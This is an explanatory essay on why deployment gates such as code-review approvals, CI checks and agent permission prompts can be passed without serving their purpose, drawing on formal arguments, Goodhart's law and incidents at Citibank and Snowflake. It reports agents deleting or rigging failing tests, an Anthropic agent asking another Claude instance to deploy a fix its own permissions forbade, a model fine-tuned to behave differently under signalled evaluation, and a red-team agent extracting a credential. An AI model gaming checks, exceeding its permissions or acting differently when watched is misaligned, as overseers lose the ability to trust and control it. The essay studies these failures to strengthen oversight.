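# Why mechanical access controls fail to encode the intent behind AI deployment gates

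## What a deployment gate is and what it can check

A deployment gate is a checkpoint that an AI model or a software change must pass before it takes effect. One kind applies to new AI models. Before a release, the developer tests the model and compares the results with limits it set beforehand, called evaluation thresholds. The other kind is older and far more common, and it stands between a proposed software change and production, the running system that customers use. Software teams relied on it for years when people wrote every change, but now the author is often an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out a task over many steps, here by writing code, running it and submitting the result.

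Estimates of how often agents draft code changes vary by source. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, a pull request is a proposal to change a shared body of code. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests opened there in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which cites GitHub's annual report. An outside count was lower. Amplifying (2026), which publishes a daily index of coding agents, sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests and found a visible sign of an agent on 17.8% of them. Both figures can be right, because an agent may not leave a visible sign and GitHub's totals generally include private code.

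The share is higher still at the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to a report on the company's stock-market prospectus (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). The prospectus doesn't define "contribution", so the figure is hard to compare with those of other companies. But Claude's share has clearly risen. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put it above 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

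Most of the gates that this code meets use mechanical controls. A mechanical control tests recorded facts against a fixed rule, such as whether two approvals are on file, and involves no interpretation. The gating intent is what the people who set up the gate want it to secure, and they seldom write it down next to the rule. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, does describe the intent behind his company's controls in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. They are meant to stop an agent that an attacker has taken over or misled from introducing a malicious change, to stop agents from trusting poisoned third-party code, and to catch ordinary security flaws, which now arrive in greater numbers. No database field records whether these aims have been met, so a mechanical control can only check for recorded evidence that people expect to accompany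 safety, and that evidence differs from step to step.

### One change through the pipeline

Suppose customers of a web service complain that its invoice page leaves out the last invoice. A developer gives the complaint to an agent, which writes a fix. The team keeps its main code on a protected branch, a line of the code's history that accepts changes only under conditions the team has chosen. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists the available conditions.

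The agent first opens a pull request. The platform then records which account proposed the change and stores the diff, the line-by-line difference between the old code and the new. A team can also require every commit (a saved step in the history) to carry a verified cryptographic signature. These measures are meant to ensure that no change goes in unseen and that someone is accountable for it. But an account name is weak evidence of who wrote the code. If the agent works under the developer's login, the record lists the developer, who may not have read any of the code. Clinton, at Anthropic, recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a single purpose and only the permissions it needs.

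Next comes the required approval, a rule that someone other than the author must record consent before the change proceeds. It is one form of separation of duties, the practice of dividing a sensitive action so that no single person can complete it alone. GitHub's software counts the approving reviews from accounts with write permission, meaning accounts that may alter the code, and compares the count with the number the team chose. The team can then tighten the rule:

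- It can demand approval from a code owner, the person or group responsible for the files in question.
- It can have approvals lapse when the diff changes. GitHub stores the state of the diff at the moment of approval, so a contributor cannot get a harmless change approved and then add something else to it.
- It can demand that somebody other than the last person to push (upload) new commits approve that last push. This is a compromise for large changes with many reviewers, and GitHub calls lapsing approvals the safer choice for a team worried about hijacked pull requests.

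The team wanted a second person to understand the change and judge it fit. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* describes the reviewer's contribution as context: past incidents, odd cases the team remembers, and operating constraints that nobody wrote into the repository. For the invoice page, that might be knowing that some old accounts share a customer number. The tighter settings each close a known gap and bring the record closer to the team's purpose. But they check only which account approved, when, and on which version, and those facts don't show whether the reviewer understood the change.

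Not every team asks for a human reviewer. Anthropic sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for regulated or critical parts. AI agents review the rest, and people check a sample of the automated approvals. Elsewhere, the lack of human review may be less deliberate. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research that found no record of human review on 61.4% of agents' pull requests.

Meanwhile, the CI checks run. These are automated tests that must pass before a code change can merge. CI stands for continuous integration, the practice of testing each change as it arrives. The team wants evidence that the invoice fix works and that it broke nothing else. One test might load a customer with eleven invoices and count the rows on the page. Another might request a different customer's invoices and check that the request is refused.

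The merge control, though, reads only a status attached to the commit. GitHub accepts "successful", "skipped" or "neutral", so a test that never ran can satisfy the requirement. Any person or program with write permission can set the status, unless the team has named one app as the only accepted source. GitHub's "loose" setting also allows a merge when the tests ran against an out-of-date copy of the main code, so two changes that each pass alone can fail together after the merge.

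An AI model's review of the code can also reach the gate as a number. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* describes a setup in which the model's findings don't approve or block a change by themselves, but an engineer can make the merge depend on how many severe findings there are. A model-based reviewer goes further, because it is an AI model that itself approves or denies another agent's proposed actions.

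Merging joins the change to the main code. At this step the machine checks little that is new, only whether all the conditions hold at once and whether the account has the right to merge. If the team has asked for it, the machine also checks that every comment thread on the pull request is marked "resolved". That setting is meant to ensure that somebody dealt with each objection, but the record shows only that somebody closed the thread. A formal objection is not much more binding, because when a reviewer who requested changes is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the blocking review. GitHub can also merge automatically as soon as the conditions hold, in which case no person makes a final decision.

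The program that installs the new code on the servers presents a deployment credential, which is a secret key or token. The production system checks whether the credential is valid and whether its role includes deploying. The permission scope of a credential or role is the set of actions it technically allows. Authority is the set of actions that the person delegating a task meant to allow, and the invoice agent's authority probably ended at proposing a fix. A production system can look up permission scope, but it has no record of authority unless someone has made the two match.

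People restrict deployment credentials so that only code that has gone through the earlier steps goes live, and to limit the damage an agent can do if it errs or an attacker takes control of it. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that responds to alerts by reading the logs, looking for the cause and, in some cases, writing a fix. The agent has permission only to write new documents, post in company channels and read production logs, so it cannot deploy what it has written.

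### Four outcomes

A change can meet or fail the condition at each step. Separately, it can have or lack the assurance people wanted from that step, such as a real examination or real evidence that the code works. In the table, "intent served" means the change has that assurance.

| | Intent served | Intent not served |
|---|---|---|
| **Condition met** | Sound pass: a colleague who knows the billing code reads the invoice fix, understands it and approves. | False pass: the agent deletes the test that its fix fails, and the remaining tests succeed. |
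| **Condition not met** | Needless block: an outside expert examines the fix closely and approves it, but her account lacks write permission, so the approval does not count. | Sound block: a test shows that the fix exposes another customer's invoices, and the platform refuses the merge. |

A false pass occurs when a change meets the control's condition but does not serve the gating intent. The example in the table is realistic. GitHub warns reviewers that some agents, when they fail a CI check, remove the tests, skip a step, or add a fragment to the test command that makes it always report success.

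Needless blocks do less visible harm, but they make refusals a poor measure of bad work. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites research in which only 35.7% of the rejected agent pull requests examined showed a clear failure by the agent. The rest were not all needless blocks, since a team may turn down working code for its own reasons, but they suggest that counting rejections overstates how often agents get things wrong.

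The table has no cell for circumvention, because it covers only cases where the gate holds. Circumvention means getting past a gate without meeting its condition. For example, if a bug in the hosting platform let the invoice agent write straight to the protected branch with no approval on file, that would be circumvention, and the fix would be to repair the bug. A false pass involves no such bug, because the software applied its rule correctly.

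A misconfigured gate is another kind of problem, and usually easier to fix. By default, GitHub exempts administrators from a protected branch's restrictions, so a team may believe it requires approval for everyone's changes when it doesn't. An administrator who pushes unreviewed code under this default has neither met nor evaded the approval requirement, because it didn't apply to them. The team can fix this by switching off the exemption, whereas false passes can still occur when every setting is correct.

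Honest mistakes are harder to separate from false passes. Suppose a competent reviewer spends an hour on the invoice fix and still overlooks a fault. The intent behind a required approval is better described as informed examination by a second person, which did happen here. If the intent were "no bugs in production", every bug that got past a reviewer would count as a false pass, and the term would be useless. The test for a false pass is therefore whether what the record stands for really happened.

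The same question applies to tests, though the answer can be a matter of degree. GitHub describes code that compiles, passes every test and is still wrong, and two of its examples seem to get different answers. One is a missing permission check on a path through the code that no test reaches. The successful status was never evidence about that path, so this is a false pass. The other is a race condition, a fault that depends on the exact timing of simultaneous operations, which in this case appears only at scale. It may have escaped tests as thorough as anyone could reasonably have written, which would make it an honest miss. People will have to argue case by case about how thorough the tests should have been.

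Several of these distinctions are hard to apply to an incident at Anthropic. After a model upgrade, the alert-handling agent, on its own initiative, messaged another instance of Claude that could write code and asked it over the company's Slack to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt.

The request looks like attempted circumvention, since the agent was trying to bring about a deployment that its own credential ruled out. But posting in company channels was one of the agent's three permissions, and nothing in Clinton's account suggests that the second agent would have needed to exceed its own. His lesson is closer to misconfiguration, because it is that anyone who sets an agent's limits has to count its access to other agents, and has to base those limits on access and actions instead of relying on the model's instructions. The request was also partly in line with the company's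 wishes, since Anthropic wants such fixes to go through a separate system of agent and human reviewer, and this one did end up with a human reviewer. Which label fits depends on the gate. The first agent's permission scope gave a false pass to a request that its designers had not foreseen, but the later review gate worked.

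## Why a check can be passed without its purpose being served

Some false passes come from careless rules, and a team can prevent them by writing better rules. For example, if an agent can edit the test command so that it always reports success, the team can lock the file. Other false passes can be prevented by no change to the rule, because the record the rule checks omits the information needed to tell whether the check's purpose was served.

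### Two approvals with the same record

The first premise is that a mechanical control decides on recorded facts. In *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents inside companies, each proposed action comes with seven recorded items: the agent's identity, the operation, the resource, the purpose, the context, the submitted evidence and the time. Fixed rules turn these into "allow", "review" or "deny". Any matching prohibition blocks the action, and an action that matches no rule or lacks required evidence goes to review. Although purpose is one of the seven items, the rule tests only the entry in that field. If the entry is "fix invoice page" and everything else on file is the same, the rule produces the same decision whatever the agent is actually doing.

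The second premise is that the intent behind a gate often concerns facts that nobody records, such as whether a reviewer understood a change or why an agent requested a permission. Some of these facts, such as what people will do with a model after its release, don't exist yet when the check runs.

A required approval leaves very little on file. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews* mainly lists the reviewer's account, the account's relation to the project, the time, the commit, the state "APPROVED" and the review's text. Reviewers must supply the text when they request changes or comment, but they can leave it empty when they approve.

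Suppose a colleague who knows the billing code spends forty minutes reviewing the invoice fix. She remembers that some old accounts share a customer number, checks that the fix handles them, and approves at 3:10 without a comment. Now suppose instead that she is busy, opens the pull request at 3:09, and approves at 3:10 without a comment. The two approvals leave identical records: the same account, state, time and commit, and no comment text. The team wanted an informed examination and got one only in the first case. A rule that relies only on this record must treat both approvals the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

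### The proof

Let W be the set of possible situations and X the set of possible records. Each situation w leaves a record o(w), where o: W → X. Let I(w) be 1 if w serves the intent and 0 otherwise. A mechanical control is a rule P: X → {0,1}, where 1 means pass and 0 means block. A perfect control would satisfy P(o(w)) = I(w) for every w in W.

Suppose there are two situations with o(w₁) = o(w₂) but I(w₁) ≠ I(w₂). If P were perfect, then

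I(w₁) = P(o(w₁)) = P(o(w₂)) = I(w₂),

which contradicts the assumption. So no perfect P exists.

The proof holds however complicated P is, so a longer rule or an AI model does no better if given only the same record. Randomness doesn't help either. A rule that passes this record with probability q wrongly passes the careless approval with probability q and wrongly blocks the careful one with probability 1 − q, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

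Conversely, if situations with the same record never differ in whether they serve the intent, a rule can be perfect by giving each record the answer that all its situations share. Some purposes meet this condition. If a team only wants to be sure that the merged code is the code a colleague approved, the commit identifier is enough in practice.

A rule can still be right most of the time even if one pair of cases conflicts. Suppose a real examination took place in 90% of the cases with an empty approval. A rule that passes those cases is wrong 10% of the time, while a rule that blocks them is wrong 90% of the time. Passing them is the better rule, and no rule can lower the error rate below 10% unless something else is recorded.

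Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, uses the name Knowledge of Preconditions principle for a general form of this reasoning about systems whose parts act on local information. If a condition must hold whenever an agent takes an action, the agent must know that it holds. "Knowing" here means that the condition is true in every situation the agent can't tell apart from the present one. In one of his examples, a cash machine may pay only customers with enough credit. When it loses its connection to the bank, it must refuse Alice, who has plenty of money, because its information would be the same if she had none.

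Likewise, a gate that must never give a false pass has to block every record that a bad situation could also have produced. For approvals like the one above, that means blocking all of them. Teams that want to merge any work therefore accept some false passes.

The same argument applies to tests of AI models, with a probability distribution in place of a single record. If models produce the same distribution of results under a test but behave differently outside it, no decision rule based on the observed behaviour can tell them apart (Santos-Grueiro, 2026, *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*). Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and found that its behaviour diverged when the prompt only implied one. This shows that such a difference can arise in practice, but one purpose-built model cannot show that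 it is common. Santos-Grueiro maintains that testing is still informative, because it can find failures and put bounds on behaviour under the conditions tested.

### Recording more facts

The obvious reply is to record more. This can work, because it replaces o with a finer function that may separate the two situations.

Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* gives a hypothetical example. A company caps each transaction at $1,000. An agent that has to pay $5,000 makes five transfers of $1,000, and each one passes because a check on a single transfer can't distinguish part of a large payment from an ordinary small one. The company could catch the split payment by also recording the payee and capping the daily total. But the agent could then spread the transfers over five days, and the new rule would block same-day payment of five genuine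 $1,000 invoices from one supplier.

Approvals have a similar problem. A platform could log how long the reviewer had the pull request open, which would distinguish the two afternoons above. But it wouldn't distinguish the careful review from one where she opened the page at 2:30 and went to a meeting. A compulsory comment has the same weakness, since a language model can write a plausible one in seconds. Such additions are often worth making because they rule out the most careless false approvals, but they still record only signs of understanding.

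*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a stronger version. Before a consequential action goes ahead, independent parties confirm with cryptographic signatures that its real-world preconditions hold. This is an improvement, because the agent proposing the action no longer controls the evidence. But a signature proves only that somebody made a statement, and the signer may not have checked anything. The paper acknowledges that deciding which actions need this confirmation, and what evidence to require, remains a matter of "judgement and accountability". How much of an intention a record can capture is an old question. Computer scientists have approached it through formal results on what a machine can enforce, and legal scholars through the theory of rules.

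### Repeated attempts

Nothing so far implies that false passes are frequent. Many gates probably work well most of the time, since most authors want their changes to be good and would write much the same code without the gate. Expecting false passes to be frequent requires a further premise about pressure, that anyone who wants to pass will search for what passes. The proof doesn't depend on this premise, and a gate can have conflicting pairs for years without anyone looking for them.

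The simplest way to search for a pass is to try again. If a bad change has a 2% chance of passing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false pass in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 18% after 10 attempts, first exceeds 50% at the 35th, and reaches about 64% after 50.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and the answer depends heavily on how they are related. In every row of this table, each attempt has a 2% chance of passing, as assessed before any attempts are made.

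| How the 50 attempts are related | Chance of at least one false pass |
|---|---|
| The same change goes to the same fixed test each time | 2% |
| Half of all tasks have a gap that lets 4% of attempts through, and the other half have none | 44% |
| Attempts are independent | 64% |
| The agent tries 50 different tricks, of which exactly one works | 100% |

Repeating the same attempt gains nothing against a test that always gives the same answer. Differences between tasks lower the figure, because many attempts target gates with no gap. A systematic search raises it, because each refusal rules out an option. An agent that reads the error message and adjusts is closer to the last row than to the first.

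In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect of retrying on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks with tests attached. They drew 200 solutions per task from each of several language models, accepted a solution if it passed the standard tests, and used a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether it was correct. The rate of wrong solutions that passed rose with the number of attempts, even though the models had no memory of earlier attempts. This happened because the models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went to hard tasks, where a passing solution was more likely to be wrong.

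When the team counted the harm of a false pass as four times the benefit of a correct solution, the best policy for all four models compared was to stop after at most five attempts, even if computing were free. The rise was steep for some models and gradual for others, and the team could not explain why. The models are now old, and newer ones would get different numbers, but retrying still doesn't make the tests more accurate.

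None of these models was trying to fool anyone. In one task, which asked for only the positive numbers in a list, a solution that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the standard tests contained no decimals. Keeping whatever passes is enough to produce false passes, and an agent that looks for gaps makes them more likely.

### Goodhart's law

A related problem arose in monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, found that the amount of money people held had a stable relation to their incomes and to interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for dropping direct limits on lending and relying on interest rates instead. The limits ended in 1971, and within a couple of years the relation had broken down for the broad measure of money, in Goodhart's view largely because the new regime led banks to compete for deposits in new ways. In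 1975 he stated the general point, now known as Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to fail once somebody relies on it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern with the more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

A link between record and purpose that held before a gate existed may therefore no longer hold afterwards. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways such a link can fail. In its basic model, which is itself a gate, a regulator can't observe the goal G, so it admits whatever scores at least c on a proxy M. The examples below apply the paper's categories to software and AI models.

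- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so a high score is partly luck. A model that just clears an evaluation threshold is probably somewhat worse than its score. No inexact measure escapes this.
- Extremal: the link held in the ordinary range and fails outside it. Changes with many tests may have been careful ones when people wrote the tests by hand, but an agent can generate a thousand tests for a poor change.
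- Causal: someone acts on the proxy and leaves the goal where it was. If a team notices that its best-reviewed changes had long discussions and then demands ten comments on each, it will get ten comments.
- Adversarial: another party with different goals responds to the rule. Manheim and Garrabrant include here the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

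Adversarial failure, in which a model deliberately manipulates the check, is the newest kind for AI. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied language models optimizing against an imperfect learned score, did not cover it because models were then too weak to manipulate the score deliberately. The paper warned that its results might not hold once models could. Some agents delete the tests they fail, which suggests that models now can.

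Goodhart's law isn't universal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which raising the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Which one occurs depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend this to cases where the error depends on the goal. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error, and study how the expected value of G among candidates with M > m changes as the threshold m rises.

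In the case Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign, goal and error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error. Raising the threshold then keeps improving the expected goal among the candidates that pass. If the errors are independent of the goal and the goal's variance is four times theirs, the expected goal at high thresholds grows about 0.8 times as fast as the threshold. The correlation between score and goal among those candidates still shrinks to zero, so the scores become less and less useful for identifying the best one.

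In their harmful case, the error is occasionally enormous, most often where the goal is low. A very high score then usually comes from a very large error. In one version, doubling an already high threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter of what it was. An evaluation with a leaked answer key might behave like this, because a near-perfect score would be better evidence of the leak than of ability. A team that raises its threshold seldom knows which case it is in, because it can't observe the errors directly.

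### What an imperfect gate is still worth

The proof shows only that no rule can be right about every situation when the record leaves out something relevant. A gate can fall far short of perfect accuracy and still stop most bad changes. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, similarly considers metrics useful even though some distortion is unavoidable.

A good track record is evidence that a gate works, but that record comes from whoever was writing the changes at the time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a mathematical result for agents that maximize an imperfect proxy. However little information a proxy carries about what people want, some proxy with that much information will improve on the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". With a sufficiently capable agent, a proxy leads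 to catastrophe unless it carries an astronomical amount of information. The catastrophe result doesn't apply directly to a merge gate, because a gate is not a reward that an agent maximizes without limit. But how well a gate works probably also depends on the capability of whoever faces it, so a gate that worked well for years on human-written changes may do worse with agents.

Imperfect gates also make bad changes harder to get through. If a bad change has a 2% chance of passing on each independent attempt, a person needs 50 attempts on average and may have to explain 49 refusals to colleagues. Retrying is much easier for an agent, so the same gate deters it less, unless the team limits retries or has someone investigate repeated refusals.

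A second gate can help far more than a stricter first one. If each gate lets 2% of bad changes through and their errors are independent, only 0.04% get past both. But two rules applied to the same record amount to one longer rule, so the proof for a single gate also covers the pair. To avoid this, the second gate has to use a fact that the first one didn't have.

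## Required approvals given without real examination

A required approval should show that a competent person looked at an action, understood it and accepted responsibility for it, but the software records only that somebody pressed a button. This gap existed when people wrote all the code, but it matters more with AI agents because they request approval far more often than colleagues did.

Much of the recent evidence comes from coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Unless the user chooses a looser setting, these agents have traditionally stopped before certain actions, shown the user the command they wanted to run and waited for a yes or no. Each prompt is a small required approval, meant to ensure that the user checks the command before it can delete files or send data elsewhere. A developer may answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a day.

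### A planted command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how closely people examine permission prompts. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered.

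The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind its "auto mode", a model that approves or blocks commands in the user's place. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Fatigue or habit probably explains some of the decline, but fast clickers get through more prompts, so the late prompts may have gone mostly to people who never read closely. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers reached 50 prompts, or whether the dangerous command came at a random point. The high approval rate at the start is a bigger problem than the decline. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so shorter sessions alone would not make this a good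 gate.

Human reviewers may catch little that a classifier misses. Anthropic reports that testers blocked 6 commands that the classifier allowed, while the classifier blocked 800 that a tester approved. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
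| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. The commands that fooled the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

The experiment has clear limits. Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead, and the testers worked in an environment built for the study, on code that wasn't theirs, with little to lose if something went wrong. Developers protecting their own files may well read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the planted command probably stood out from the unrelated work around it.

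The comparison with the classifier also counts only missed dangerous commands. Every planted command was dangerous, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The result for people doesn't depend on that comparison. Even if developers working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

Anthropic also studied real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded the harm in each session. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The stakes were real, but users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the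 two groups may have been doing different work. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, neither percentage describes ordinary use.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex, and contrasts it with the 39% of Claude's task plans that users reject.

Another explanation for a high approval rate is that most prompts concern safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer would also approve. Anthropic partly accepts this explanation, and OpenAI's figures support it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate AI agent that reviews Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. The reviewer considers every request and still approves around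 99% of them. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the products and users differ, but OpenAI's figure shows that an approval rate in the high nineties is compatible with examining every request.

The approval rate is a poor measure of a reviewer's attention because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous, and a reviewer also refuses 3% of the harmless ones for unrelated reasons. She approves 96.9% of all requests if she catches every dangerous one, and 97.0% if she catches none.

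The rejection rate for plans is also hard to interpret. A plan describes in ordinary language what to build and how. The user can compare it with what they wanted, and sending it back wastes little effort because the agent hasn't done the work yet. Many of the 39% are probably disagreements over design that have nothing to do with safety. A permission prompt, by contrast, interrupts the work, and the user has to approve or deny a single technical command that they would often have to look up to understand.

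The contrast between 97% and 39% shows that users readily say no to an agent when they can answer the question and care about it, but it doesn't show how much of the approving is careless. The planted-command experiment is better evidence of carelessness, because every tester faced a command that deserved a refusal. Together, the figures suggest that harmless requests account for most of the 97%, and that the habit of approving them carries over to the few harmful ones.

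### Permissions given in advance

Many users go further and set allow-rules, which let the agent run certain kinds of command without a prompt. A narrow rule, such as one that permits a particular test command, removes an interruption at little risk. But a rule that permits every command beginning with "python" checks only that first word. It removes nearly all protection, because Python is a general programming language and can be used to delete files, read passwords or start other programs.

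As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. That share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for Python or similar tools that amount to nearly the same thing, but it doesn't say whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who writes a rule lets the agent run nearly any command. If they are shares of users with a rule, about half do.

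Other ways of switching off the prompts are just as popular. Sixty-two percent of users have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permissions altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

In OpenAI's internal use of Codex, Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" of users had allowed in advance every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its approvals and sandbox switched off. These users work at a leading AI company, so ignorance of the risks is unlikely to be the main reason. The team blames the interruptions. Codex asks for approval of mundane network requests and simple scripts, and a long task can't run in the background if it has to wait for an answer every few minutes.

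If a user consents in advance to any command beginning with a certain word, and a dangerous one then runs, the result is a false pass. The control applied its condition correctly, but nobody examined the command.

A developer risks little by removing the prompts when the agent runs on a disposable machine with no passwords and nothing else worth stealing. Neither company reports how many of the permissive users work that way. The prompts also mainly protect the user's own machine and data, so the user has more right to remove them than to bypass a company's merge rules. That argument is weaker at work, where an agent may hold credentials to shared systems.

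OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by asking people for approval less often. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Codex took 10,000 actions, 720 of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The AI reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of those 7 cases, which left 3 questions for a person. People may well think harder about 3 questions than about 720, but neither company has published a test of this. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

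### More changes than people can read

When agents prompt people less often during the work, people can have more to review at the end. According to Anthropic, users of auto mode on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, though this may be partly because the most active developers adopted it first. Somebody still has to approve the extra changes before they merge, unless the team has dropped that requirement. At the self-driving vehicle company Nuro, for example, agents work through the night and leave finished pull requests for people to review in the morning.

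GitHub describes the same pressure in its guide to reviewing agents' work, noting that one developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch. The guide's review routine takes about ten minutes per pull request. If each session produces one pull request, a colleague needs two hours to review one developer's morning of work, and six hours to review three developers'. That leaves her little time for her own work, and she may be tempted to cut the routine short.

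Teams increasingly use AI for part of their code review. GitHub's Copilot code review has processed more than 60 million reviews and grew tenfold in less than a year, and more than one in five code reviews on GitHub now involve an agent. GitHub sells the tool, so it benefits when people believe that human reviewers can't keep up. It advises teams to run the automated review first and keep human attention for the parts that depend on judgment.

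These figures measure volume and don't show that people now review each change less carefully. *More Code, Less Reuse*, a January 2026 study that GitHub cites, provides more direct evidence. It found that agents' code contained more redundancy and more technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) than code written by people, yet reviewers felt better about approving it. If that holds generally, the number of changes is only part of the difficulty. Reviewers often treat untidy code as a sign of a careless author, but an agent's code can be tidy and still wrong.

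### Three people at Citibank

Approvals can also fail when the people involved are paying attention. In August 2020 Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent almost $900 million, most of it the bank's own money. Judge Jesse Furman described what happened in his decision in the resulting lawsuit, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021).

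The bank required one person to enter such a payment, a second to check it and a third to approve it. The easiest way to pay the interest was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal (the amount borrowed) to an internal "wash account" so that it never left the bank. The bank's written instructions required filling in all three of the software fields that controlled this diversion. The person entering the payment filled in only the one labelled "principal", and all three people believed that this was enough. The approver wrote back, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

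That message shows that he had thought about what went wrong, which makes the case quite different from a developer clicking through a prompt. People checked the payment and accepted responsibility for it without understanding what the software would do. If the rule was intended to ensure an informed examination, the payment was a false pass, even though everyone involved was probably trying to do the job properly. Asking them to concentrate harder would not have helped much, because each would have checked the same field and found it correct.

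It also explains why the third approval added so little protection. All three people misunderstood the software in the same way, and a fourth colleague with the same misunderstanding would have approved the payment too.

Before the money left, the software displayed a confirmation prompt warning that funds would go out of the bank, but the prompt didn't include the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning would have fit a correct payment too. Only the total, which was more than a hundred times too large, would have exposed the error. Permission prompts can have the same defect when they display a command but not its consequences.

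Citibank noticed the mistake the next day. Some lenders returned their share, and others kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could, partly because they had reasonably believed the payment was deliberate, since a bank like Citibank seemed very unlikely to send such a sum by accident. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2022. An approval process can also mislead outsiders, as it did here when its reputation led the lenders to trust a payment that nobody at the bank had understood.

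### The missing protection at Snowflake

A court established who had approved what at Citibank, but much less is certain about a software change at Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other businesses. On June 18, 2026, Snowflake merged a change to an automated task in one of its public code repositories. The task copied bug reports from the public into the company's internal tracking system. The change removed a step that had stopped text written by strangers from running as a command. The file also contained a condition that appeared to restrict who could trigger the task but in practice let everyone through.

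Five days later, an AI agent from the security company Wiz found the flaw and used it to obtain a working credential for the tracking system. Wiz was testing under Snowflake's programme for outside researchers and reported the flaw the same day. Snowflake fixed it at once and found no sign that anyone else had got in.

The dispute began in August, when Wiz published *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake’s Internal Jira* (Nagli, 2026). It blamed GitHub's AI tool Copilot Autofix for writing the flaw because the merged change listed the tool as a co-author. Reporters at The Hacker News then looked at the individual commits. As The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* recounts, Copilot had helped with a different file, and the unsafe edit came from a commit that GitHub attributes to a Snowflake engineer. Snowflake had "squashed" the pull request,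 combining all its commits into one that kept every co-author's name, so the listing showed only that Copilot had contributed somewhere in the pull request.

Wiz withdrew the claim about authorship the same evening and instead claimed that Copilot had checked the merged pull request and declared it clear. GitHub rejects this too. According to The Next Web, GitHub's internal review concluded that a human wrote the contributions behind the flaw and that Copilot Autofix neither wrote nor reviewed them. The Next Web considers the two positions incompatible and points out that only GitHub holds the logs that could settle the matter. Each side also has a commercial interest, since Google owns Wiz and Microsoft owns GitHub.

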